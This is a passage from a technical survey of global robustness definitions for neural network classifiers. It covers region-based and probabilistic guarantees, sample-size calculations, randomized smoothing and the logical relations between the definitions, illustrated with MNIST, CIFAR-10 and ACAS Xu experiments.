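Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on adversarial examples withstood an attack at ε = 0.031 on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. The best result on test images was 52%, from a different robust training method combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise.

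The measured distances are upper limits on the true gaps, because adding images can lower the minimum distance but never raise it. Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't imply perfect robustness on new images, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. The distances are also measured in L∞, where two images 0.737 apart could differ in just one pixel, so they don't show that the classes are well separated in Hamming distance.

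### Test sets and clusters

The simplest region is a finite list of inputs. If R is a test set, around-region robustness is local robustness at every test input. Ruan and colleagues use such a list for their mean safe radius, measured in Hamming distance. They first try to change the label by altering one pixel, then two pixels together, then three. If no change to t pixels succeeds, the safe radius is at least t. To get an upper bound, they combine the most damaging changes until the label switches, then undo any that weren't needed.

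On 5,300 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the average was about 2.1 pixels. Testing single pixels gave an estimate of 1.97 in less than 0.1 seconds per image. Testing larger sets quickly takes much more computation, as each of these small images has more than 1.2 million sets of three pixels. The lower bounds are proven only if the method tries enough brightness values for the network's Lipschitz constant. Even then, they cover only the sampled images, and an average of 2.1 can include images whose label changes when a single pixel is altered.

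In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) define regions around clusters of inputs instead of single inputs. They group the training inputs by distance and split the groups until each contains only one label. Each final cluster defines a ball around its centre, whose radius r is the average distance of its members from the centre. Using the average instead of the maximum leaves out the cluster's thinly populated edge, where the correct label is less certain. A solver then checks whether any other label scores at least as well as the cluster's own label somewhere in the ball.

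A successful check proves that the classifier gives every point in the ball of radius r the same label. An input at distance s from the centre is then locally robust with radius r − s, which falls to zero at the edge. The proofs also don't cover the space between clusters.

For one ACAS Xu network, 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest for up to 12 hours each. They proved 18 safe against every wrong label and 9 against some, while 3 checks timed out completely and 6 found counterexamples. The paper does not account for the other four. The network's developers advised that a realistic counterexample should match nearby known inputs in the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. Four of the six clusters still had counterexamples under that condition. Experts on the system judged them valid but minor.

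The 18 proofs cover smaller regions than the clusters themselves. Gopinath and colleagues built the clusters with L2 distance, which their solver couldn't handle, so they checked the L1 ball of the same radius. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. With five inputs, the L1 ball fills about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball.

On MNIST, none of the ten densest clusters was safe. In eight of them, the solver found a counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels. In each of the other two, it found counterexamples for eight of the nine.

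### Regions of activation patterns

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces in which each ReLU is either always on or always off. The network is linear within each piece, so a few inequalities describe where each label applies. In principle, one could inspect every piece without a test set, but a network with 88 ReLUs can have up to 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) on/off patterns, too many to list.

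*Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with far fewer patterns. It divides the neurons of each layer into groups, multiplies the first group whose values are all positive by a constant, sets the first whose values are all negative to zero, and leaves the other groups unchanged. The pattern depends only on the positions of these two groups. With 88 neurons in 16 groups of four and 12 groups of two, there are 273 × 157 = 42,861 patterns. Such a network classified 95.1% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network of the same size.

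Sun and colleagues then join neighbouring pieces that have the same label and look for small islands and thin protrusions, where they expect adversarial examples. The user decides what counts as small or thin, and the method estimates sizes by random sampling, so finding none does not prove that none exist. The method would also miss a large region with the wrong label. They tried the search on images of digits reduced to 4 by 4 pixels and on an artificial task with two features, where they could see that it had found the unwanted regions.

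This work led to a framework called DeepGlobal. In *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) added the condition that a boundary point counts only if a person would recognise it as a member of the class. Since people can't judge every point, the method compares points with a typical image of each class instead. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short code. Averaging the codes for a class and decoding the result gives its typical image. Every input within a set L∞ distance of that image counts as meaningful.

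For each activation pattern, a solver searches this box for an input at which two classes tie. The experiments produced such images of digits and clothing, along with adversarial examples near them, but did not prove that any network had no such images. The box is also a crude model of a class, because it may exclude a clear digit drawn slightly to one side and include a noisy version of the typical image. Zhang and colleagues suggest using several typical images per class, which would help with different styles of handwriting.

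### Categories

The two fairness verification methods that Athavale and colleagues criticised in 2024 compare only inputs with the same categorical features. Partitioning inputs this way requires no data, and a proof for one category covers every input in it. But the partition leaves no gaps within a category, as the loan example showed. It is therefore useful for checking whether a decision stays the same when a sensitive attribute changes, but not for separating two classes that differ in income.

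### Images from a generator

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, take the images that a generative model can produce as the region. They train a separate generator G_c for each class c, which turns a random noise vector z into an image. The classifier passes if, for each class,

$$P_z\bigl(F(G_c(z')) = c \ \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z - z'\| \le \rho\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

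Here ρ limits how much the noise may change, and δ is the share of noise vectors at which the classifier may fail. A small change in noise usually gives a similar image, but it can change the pixels by more than ε. Using one generator per class matters because the images from a continuous generator form a connected set. If a single generator produced all ten digits, a classifier that had to be stable at every generated image would have to give them all the same label.

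To test whether the region was realistic, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. They identified 96 correctly, and all five called 63 of them near-perfect. The remaining four images were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong digit, so even a perfect classifier would fail on some generated images.

The choice of generator affected the results considerably. One small network correctly classified 99.8% of MNIST test digits and 98.9% of digits from a generator trained on ordinary MNIST images. When the generator's training set also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the network's accuracy on generated digits fell to 92.8%. But two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of digits gave similar results.

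These figures measure accuracy without perturbations. Testing robustness would require tens of thousands of local proofs, each lasting from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take about three and a half days for one classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore only searched for counterexamples, which they found in less than a minute.

### Who decides which inputs are meaningful?

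All these regions approximate something nobody has defined. A perfect test for whether an image is a recognisable 3 would already be part of a perfect digit classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove a related result in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Building a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as classifying every input correctly.

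Attackers can also use inputs from outside the region. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might never arise in natural data. If R contains only natural images, in-region robustness could therefore hold without covering any adversarial examples. Around-region robustness covers an attacker who changes an image in R by at most ε, but not one who submits an image far from R.

One reply is that an imperfect region can still be good enough for finding faults, because a person can inspect each counterexample and see whether it matters. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which make random choices to produce inputs, and reports finding rare and varied counterexamples. An imperfect region is a bigger problem for a proof, because inspecting the proof will not reveal the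 inputs that the region left out.

For some systems, engineers can describe the region directly. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues cites a draft ISO standard that defines a network's domain as its possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. Such a description is realistic for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds with known physical limits, but much less realistic for photographs.

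A system could also reject inputs outside the region R, which is easy to check when R is a ball or a box. But it receives only the perturbed input, so it cannot determine whether the original was in R. To keep labeling users' slightly perturbed inputs, it must accept every input within ε of R, including those an attacker made from scratch. Around-region robustness still guarantees that these inputs get the label of the nearby part of R. The system gives no label to inputs farther away, so an attacker can force it to abstain by moving an input more than ε from R.

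### When the correct label changes

Even in a well-chosen region, the requirement causes errors if ε is too large. Suppose a classifier labels an image of a digit correctly and is locally robust there. If a change smaller than ε turns the image into a different digit, the classifier must keep the old label, which is now wrong. Researchers call this excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, though the paper's definition did not limit the size of the change.

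Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes of this kind in MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted images of other classes, found the closest one, and moved the digit towards it by at most ε. One researcher also edited digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% of images. At 0.4, the program succeeded for 37% and hand editing succeeded for 88%.

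They tested these images on a network proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that radius, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label still applied to the changed images.

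The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured don't prevent this. The smallest gap in the MNIST training set is 0.737, which is more than 2ε when ε = 0.3, so a classifier can be accurate and robust at every image in the set. Yet people saw a new digit in about a fifth of the images that the program altered by 0.3. Images of different digits are farther apart in the dataset than they need to be for people to tell them apart, probably because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which leaves out many intermediate shapes. CIFAR-10 may have the same problem. Its training set allows radii up to 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people.

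Training for robustness made these errors more common. People gave a new label to some of the program's images at 0.4. An ordinary network assigned the new label to 51% of those images, while five robust networks did so for between 8% and 27%. Adding small rotations and shifts to robust training helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

A smaller ε reduces excessive invariance but leaves more harmless changes uncovered. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird plainly visible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one guaranteed to ignore only smaller changes may misclassify the noisy image.

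Ambiguous images also distort verification results, because a tool reports a violation whenever the label changes, even if the new label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples from a leading verifier. In one, the network changed its answer from 0 to 6 on an image of a 0 that also resembled a 6. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.03, they judged by hand that the new label was visually justified in 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11%. (The paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network, the figure was just under 6%.

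They then relaxed the requirement by using nine other networks to produce a set of acceptable labels for each original digit. The verifier reported a violation only if the label was outside that set. Unjustified alarms fell to about 3% of counterexamples, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Most of the violations at this radius were therefore real mistakes by the network, which a more tolerant definition would not remove.

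## What does a probabilistic guarantee over inputs say?

The remaining way to weaken the naive definition is to allow exceptions, for instance by requiring a stable label at only 99.9% of the inputs a classifier will receive. Researchers can test this requirement on a random sample instead of searching the whole input space, so they can apply it to networks far too large for the verifiers described earlier.

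A figure such as 99.9% can refer to three different probabilities, however, and a guarantee about one may reveal little about the others.

### Three different probabilities

Take a classifier that returns the sign of a number. Its inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and ε is 0.1.

The vulnerable share is the probability that a random input has a differently labelled input within ε. Only inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 have one, so the share is 0.2/20, or 1%. The isoperimetric bounds given earlier are lower limits on this share.

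The noise failure rate is the probability that a random perturbation of a random input changes the input's label. If the perturbation is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, an input at distance d from zero changes label with probability (0.1 − d)/0.2, which falls from 50% at the boundary to zero at a distance of 0.1. This probability averages 25% over the vulnerable inputs, which are 1% of all inputs, so the noise failure rate is 0.25%.

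The sampling risk is the probability that an unlucky sample leads to a false conclusion. If 1% of inputs are vulnerable, someone who checks 100 random inputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no vulnerable ones. Testing more inputs reduces the sampling risk but doesn't change the other two probabilities, which depend only on the classifier, the inputs and the perturbations.

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani and colleagues called the vulnerable share the adversarial frequency. They also defined the adversarial severity, the average distance from a vulnerable input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. In the example, the severity is 0.05.

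### How many inputs to test

Suppose a share p of all inputs is vulnerable and someone draws n inputs independently. The probability that none of them is vulnerable is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 0.1%, the sample must be large enough that a classifier with p at 0.1% or more would rarely pass:

$$0.999^n \le 0.001 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.999} \approx 6{,}904.3$$

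If 6,905 randomly drawn inputs are all robust, we can say with 99.9% confidence that the vulnerable share of inputs is below 0.1%. The confidence level means that a classifier with a vulnerable share of 0.1% or more would pass this test with probability at most 0.1%. It is not the probability that this particular classifier satisfies the claim.

Halving the permitted share roughly doubles the number of draws, while dividing the sampling risk by ten adds only about 2,300 draws. A test that tolerates one failure needs about 9,230 draws, and the tester has to choose before starting whether to allow that failure. If the tester instead repeated the original test until it passed, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

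Estimating an unknown share takes far more draws than showing that it is small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees an estimate within *a* of the true share if the number of draws *n* is at least ln(2/δ)/(2*a*²), where δ is the sampling risk. For an error of at most 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence, that is 3.8 million draws.

None of these formulas contains the number of input dimensions, because each draw counts only as a pass or a failure. The hard part is deciding whether a draw passes. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) calls the procedure that decides this a local robustness oracle. If the oracle is a verifier, it may fail to prove some robust inputs robust, but that only makes the test too strict. An attack used as the oracle may miss label changes, so a sample with no failures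 shows only that this attack rarely succeeds.

### Random noise is much weaker than an attack

One can measure the noise failure rate without an oracle by drawing an input, perturbing it at random and comparing the two labels. But in high dimensions, this rate can be far below the vulnerable share.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the shortest L2 perturbation that changes a label with the length needed in a random direction. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the random perturbation typically has to be about √d times as long, which is 28 times for an MNIST image and 388 times for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Nearly the same holds for boundaries that curve only slightly. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

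Suppose an MNIST image lies ε/4 from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who can move the image by ε can go four times as far as needed to cross the boundary, but a perturbation of length ε in a random direction crosses it with a probability of about one in a trillion.

Some methods study random perturbations of a single input. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from linear functions that worst-case verifiers already compute as lower bounds on the predicted class's lead over a rival within the ball. A worst-case verifier checks that such a bound is positive everywhere in the ball, while PROVEN calculates the probability that it is positive when the noise follows a known distribution. Accepting a probability of 99.99% instead of certainty raised the certified radius by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. The 99.99% is a probability over the noise, and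 it carries no sampling error because PROVEN does not sample.

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) covers rotations, colour shifts and blurs, which can change many pixels by a large amount. The method samples perturbed versions of one image and counts one as a success only if every softmax output moves by less than half the margin. This is the 2η rule, so some harmless perturbations count as failures. The paper's version of Hoeffding's inequality remains valid when the tester keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough.

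Other definitions let the input vary too. Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed an early one in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). It requires a Lipschitz condition on the outputs to hold with high probability for pairs of real-world inputs within ε of each other. Like other limits on scores, this condition still allows the label to change. To avoid checking every pair, they combine bounds on the network's behaviour with importance sampling, which draws informative cases more often and corrects for doing so. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) built gRoMA, a tool that estimates robustness to random perturbations separately for each class.

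Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose tower robustness, the probability that a classifier correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input. They introduced it because earlier definitions require several parameters, such as a tolerated share of bad perturbations at each input and a significance level for testing it. Their method still uses both in its intermediate steps. For each image, it tests whether at most 10% of perturbations are mislabelled, with a 10% chance of a wrong conclusion. A formula then converts the share of images that pass into a lower bound on tower robustness. With these settings, the bound cannot exceed 74%, even for a classifier that never fails, though smaller values of the two parameters raise this limit.

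On CIFAR-10, with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the best of six networks had a lower bound on tower robustness above 90.6%. A network trained for worst-case certification had one of the lowest bounds, so tower robustness can rank networks very differently from verified robust accuracy. Verified robust accuracy is also a lower bound on tower robustness, because a certified correct label does not change under any allowed perturbation.

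A more direct way to estimate tower robustness is to perturb each of the 10,000 test images once and compute the fraction the classifier labels correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, that fraction would be within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. This method doesn't need a tolerance at each image.

### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Li and colleagues define a range of guarantees between the noise failure rate and the vulnerable share. An input fails if more than a share t of the perturbations in its ball change the label. In the sign example with t = 10%, the inputs between −0.08 and 0.08 fail, which is 0.8% of all inputs. At t = 0 the vulnerable 1% fail, and at t = 50% none do.

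A probabilistic guarantee can require the classifier to keep its original label or to give the correct one. If the label has to be correct, the failure rate can't be lower than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

They tested a network that recognises handwritten characters from 50 classes, using images from a probabilistic program that imitates human handwriting. With 800 characters per run, the average results over 30 runs were:

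| Tolerated share of bad perturbations (t) | Characters that pass |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

For about a fifth of the characters, therefore, some perturbations change the label, but they make up less than one in 100,000 of all perturbations. If the share were 10⁻¹⁵, someone testing a million random perturbations a second would need about 32 years, on average, to find one. An attack guided by the network's gradients may need only seconds. The pass rate is still falling when the allowed share reaches 10⁻¹⁵, so the proportion of characters that are vulnerable may be well above 26.5%.

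To measure such small shares, Li and colleagues used multi-level splitting. It starts with 200 random perturbations, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the label, generates new ones that come at least as close, and repeats. If the label first changes after about six rounds, the share is roughly 10⁻⁶. This was too slow to run on every character, so they applied it to 60. For the other 740, they recorded the average and spread of the margin over 200 perturbations and used the pattern in the first 60 to predict the share. Each run took just under two hours.

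The approach is called PAC verification, for "probably approximately correct", because its estimate is meant to be close to the truth with high probability. For 800 characters, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 4.8 percentage points with 95% confidence. But this bound assumes an exact measurement at each character, and the predictions add an error that the formal guarantee doesn't cover.

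### Every radius and confidence threshold at once

The figure of 6,905 applies to one requirement chosen in advance. Blohm and colleagues want a single sample to cover every combination of a radius ε and a confidence threshold τ. Their guarantee is the one-sided confidence guarantee with exceptions:

$$P\bigl(\text{safe radius at } x < \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{conf}(x) \ge \tau\bigr) < \frac{p}{c}$$

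The safe radius is the distance the oracle reports to the nearest input with a different label. Inputs that are both confident and unsafe make up less than a share p of all inputs, and confident inputs make up at least a share c, so less than p/c of confident inputs are unsafe. The sample must also show that enough inputs reach the confidence threshold τ, since otherwise the guarantee could be vacuous.

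The method relies on a kind of sample called an ε-net. The ε in that name is a probability, not a radius, so we call it p here. Given a family of sets, a sample is a net if it contains at least one point from every set whose probability is p or more. Here, each set consists of the inputs that violate one combination of ε and τ. If a net contains no violation of a combination, the total probability of its violations is below p.

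The number of pixels doesn't matter because each input, even an image with a million pixels, becomes one point on a two-dimensional plot, with its safe radius on one axis and its confidence on the other. For any combination of ε and τ, the violations are the points in the corner where the radius is below ε and the confidence is at least τ.

The number of points needed depends on how complex the family of corners is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the corners can pick out every subset. Two points form such a set if one has the smaller radius and the other has the higher confidence. Three points never do, because any corner that contains both the point with the largest radius and the point with the lowest confidence contains all three, so at least one subset cannot be picked out. The VC dimension is therefore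 2.

The proof imagines a second sample of the same size s. A corner with probability p should contain about sp of its points. If all 2s points are divided at random between the two samples, the probability that at least sp/2 points in a given corner all land in the second sample is at most 2^(−sp/2). The corners can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s points, so it is enough that

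$$(2s)^2\, 2^{-sp/2} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{2}\left(1 - e^{-sp/8}\right)$$

The last factor allows for an atypical second sample. Half of the sampling risk δ goes to the net and half to the estimate of how many inputs get confident predictions. With p = 0.01%, c = 1% and δ = 1%, the sample size is 989,534, and fewer than 1% of confident predictions may be unsafe. About 46,000 draws would be enough to bound p for a single combination chosen in advance.

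Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. Their oracle was either an attack, with a sample size of 989,534, or the verifier auto_LiRPA, with a sample size of 31,635 and a looser limit of 5% on unsafe confident predictions. They checked the guarantees against 10,000 test images. In 211 of 230 trials, the guarantee held on the test images at every confidence threshold it covered. The other 19 trials violated it, which is more than expected from a sampling risk of 1%. For the largest network trained to resist attacks, the highest failure rate was 1.7%, above the limit of 1%.

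They suspect that their samples were not fully representative. They did not have a million independent images, so they took about 10,000 held-out images from each collection and made roughly 80 to 100 copies of each image with random noise added. Five of the six violations for one MNIST design came from a single group of held-out images.

### Describing the whole distribution

Researchers can report how safe radii vary across inputs instead of choosing one radius and reporting one share. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the distribution of the largest L∞ radius at which a correctly classified input provably keeps its label. Among correctly classified inputs, the share whose radius is below ε is the share vulnerable at ε. Two networks can have the same verified robust accuracy at one ε but different distributions, for example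 if many passing inputs have radii just above ε in the first network, while those in the second have radii well above it.

Bosman and colleagues computed these radii for 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each image, a verifier tried radii from a list of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399. They saved time by running two attempts in parallel, because a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one.

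The radii of training and test images did not differ significantly. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. If this held in general, a few measurements would be enough to predict the radii of unseen inputs. But with 100 images, the observed distribution can differ from the fitted curve by about 13 percentage points before the standard test rejects the fit. The test is therefore weak evidence about the rare inputs with very small radii. Even 100 robust images in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that less than about 3% of inputs are vulnerable.

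The pattern also did not hold for most networks trained to resist attacks. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, exact verification was too slow to give precise distributions.

### Cheap approval under worst-case perturbations

Li and colleagues argue that a small share of bad perturbations is tolerable partly because defences such as randomized smoothing can handle them. Smoothing turns stability under random noise into a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the original classifier's labels for noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share q of the copies get the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(q) can change that label. For σ = 0.5 and q = 99%, this bound is 1.16. Estimating q precisely enough takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image.

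Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of these runs with a proxy certificate. The proxy adds noise to the received image once, runs the network once and approves the prediction if the top score exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a label that an attacker has changed. The guarantee is that, under the worst perturbation of a random clean input, the probability of a false approval is at most α, which they set to 5%.

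To choose the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on n unlabelled images. If it certifies a clean image, no perturbation within ε can change that image's label, so false approvals can come only from the images it rejects. They choose the lowest threshold at which the number k of rejected images that the proxy approves satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

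The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker can perturb an image to make approval more likely. For ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%, so with 500 images k can be at most 12. At ε = 0.75 it is 0.08%, and even k = 0 would require about 1,200 images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 images and report no result for the basic method at ε = 0.75. A variant that tests each calibration image with up to 20,000 noise samples does reach that radius.

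For one network on ImageNet at ε = 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images and the proxy approved 56.1%. Smoothing needed 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy needed 51, 50 of them to choose the label by majority vote. The proxy's measured error rate was 2.3%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an image raised approvals to 72.4% but required 829 runs per image on average. At ε = 0.5, the proxy alone approved 29.0% of images and smoothing certified 54.7%.

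The 5% limit is a share of all images, not just approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false under attack without breaking the guarantee. The limit applies to the average rate over possible calibration sets. This average already includes the sampling risk, so the rate for an unlucky set can exceed 5%. In the test at radius zero, one image network had a measured rate of 5.8%.

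### What each method assumes

| Work | What is random | Source of inputs | Check at each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | The noise | One given input, with a known noise distribution | Linear bounds on the network |
| Zhang and colleagues | The perturbation | One given image | Running the network |
| Mu and Lim | Input and perturbation | A test set, treated as a random sample | Running the network |
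| Li and colleagues | Input and perturbation | A probabilistic program | An estimated share of bad perturbations |
| Blohm and colleagues | The input | Independent draws, approximated by noisy copies of held-out images | An attack or a verifier |
| Bosman and colleagues | Nothing, since the result is descriptive | The first images in a dataset | An exact verifier with a time limit |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Clean input, calibration set and noise | Unlabelled images exchangeable with future clean inputs | A smoothing certificate during calibration, then the proxy |

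Inputs are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

### Attackers choose their inputs

A low noise failure rate offers little protection against someone who chooses the perturbation. A low vulnerable share limits such an attacker, but only if the original input is random. If the share is 0.1% and the attacker can search through 1,000 random inputs, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 63%.

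Zhang and colleagues defend residual risk by citing an international safety guide, which accepts that some risk remains after every precaution. They draw a comparison with wireless networks, which are useful even though they occasionally lose messages. Their argument is good when failures are random, such as those caused by a car's camera shaking on a bumpy road, but less convincing when someone is looking for failures.

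Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive. This is reasonable if the attacker tampers with other people's photographs in transit, but not if the attacker writes malware and can test many versions before releasing one. They recommend their method where a bounded error is tolerable, for example in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the certificate that takes more computation.

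### When the distribution shifts

A sample supports claims only about the distribution it came from. Blohm and colleagues calculate how much of their guarantee survives a change. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. The limit on unsafe confident predictions then rises from p/c to

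$$\frac{p + \Lambda}{c - \Lambda}$$

With p = 0.01% and c = 1%, the original limit is 1%. A shift of Λ = 0.1% raises it to 12%, and a shift of Λ = 0.5% raises it above 100%, where the guarantee rules nothing out. A larger c makes the limit less sensitive to the shift but restricts the guarantee to thresholds that more inputs reach.

The theorem probably gives no useful limit for the paper's own experiments. Noisy MNIST digits are easy to tell from ordinary ones, whose background is perfectly black, so Λ is close to 1. But the proof only requires the safe radii and confidences to have similar distributions, and a little noise may barely change those. The tests on real images mostly succeeded, which suggests that the distributions were usually similar.

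Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent unlabelled inputs. This takes little effort, but the operator has to notice the shift first, and the recent inputs must be clean. If an attacker has already perturbed them, they no longer represent the distribution the guarantee is about.

### Rare inputs

A guarantee that holds on average over all inputs can fail completely for one group of them. If one input in 2,000 shows a rare traffic sign, every image of that sign could be vulnerable while the overall vulnerable share stays below 0.1%. The sign may matter a great deal despite being rare. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report error rates by class, which can exceed α when a class is rare.

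One remedy is to test each group separately. For ten groups, the basic calculation requires 6,905 robust draws from each, or 69,050 in total. Keeping the sampling risk at 0.1% for all ten claims together raises the requirement to about 9,200 per group. It is hard to collect that many inputs from a rare group, and a generator used to produce the missing ones has to be accurate for the inputs on which it has the least data. Separate tests also cover only the groups that someone has defined.

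## Which definitions imply which?

Wang and colleagues end the global robustness discussion in their 2024 survey by calling for more work on how the existing definitions relate to each other. Most of these relations take only a few lines to prove. Results below without a named source follow directly from the definitions.

### One classifier under every definition

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues used a tiny classifier to show that their two confidence guarantees differ. It takes any number x and assigns a score of x to class A and 0 to class B. It returns A when x is zero or more and B otherwise. The margin is the distance from x to 0, and the confidence is σ(|x|), where σ is the sigmoid function.

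The table applies each definition to this classifier with radius ε = 1.5. The last column assumes inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10. R consists of the intervals from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3.

| Definition | Result at ε = 1.5 | Inputs it covers | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fails, for example at −0.1 and 0.1 | – | – |
| Score tolerance | Holds for η = 1.5 | More than 3 from 0, by the 2η rule | 70% |
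| One-sided confidence | Holds for τ of at least 0.818 | More than 1.5 from 0 | 85% |
| Symmetric confidence | Holds for τ of at least 0.679 | More than 0.75 from 0 | 92.5% |
| Abstention, network built for ε/2 | Holds, with ⊥ up to 0.75 from 0 | More than 0.75 from 0 | 92.5% |
| In-region, both inputs in R | Holds | All of R | 20% |
| Around-region, one input in R | Fails, for example at 1 and −0.5 | – | – |
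| Vulnerable share | 15% | – | – |

The input −1.5 determines the one-sided threshold. It has label B, while 0, which is within ε of it, has label A. The confidence at −1.5 is σ(1.5), or 0.818, so with any lower τ the guarantee would cover this input and fail. The symmetric version only rules out pairs where the classifier is confident on both inputs. Two inputs with different labels and at most 1.5 apart cannot both be more than 0.75 from 0, so the symmetric threshold is σ(0.75), or 0.679.

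The symmetric version covers a larger share of inputs than the one-sided version but compares them with fewer neighbours, so its guarantee is not necessarily stronger.

### Covered inputs and their neighbours

Most definitions that concern labels specify which inputs they cover and whether each covered input is compared with every input within ε or only the covered ones.

| Covered inputs | Compared only with covered inputs | Compared with every input within ε |
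|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Naive | Naive |
| Confidence above τ | Symmetric | One-sided |
| Inputs in a region R | In-region | Around-region |
| Inputs that get a label instead of ⊥ | The abstaining definition | Every answer is locally robust, as in a GloRo Net built for ε |

The confidence guarantees are therefore region guarantees in which the network's own scores define the region.

In each row, the guarantee on the right implies the one on the left, because the left one covers only a subset of the same comparisons. Athavale and colleagues proved this for confidence. They also showed that a one-sided guarantee at τ implies the symmetric guarantee at τ and at every higher threshold.

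A guarantee that holds for a set of inputs also holds for any subset of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen rely on this when they cover every possible image, including noise, since a proof for all images also covers the meaningful ones, whichever images those are.

With two classes, the high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues implies the symmetric guarantee for the same perturbations, even though it protects only confident "malicious" labels. Any pair that violated the symmetric guarantee would contain a confident "malicious" input that a perturbation could make "benign", which the high-confidence property rules out.

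### Half the radius is enough

A one-sided guarantee at radius ε/2 implies the symmetric guarantee at radius ε, with the same τ, if the input space is convex and distance is L2 or L∞. If two confident inputs are within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so it must share its label with both, and the two inputs therefore have the same label. Leino and colleagues used this midpoint argument for their abstaining network.

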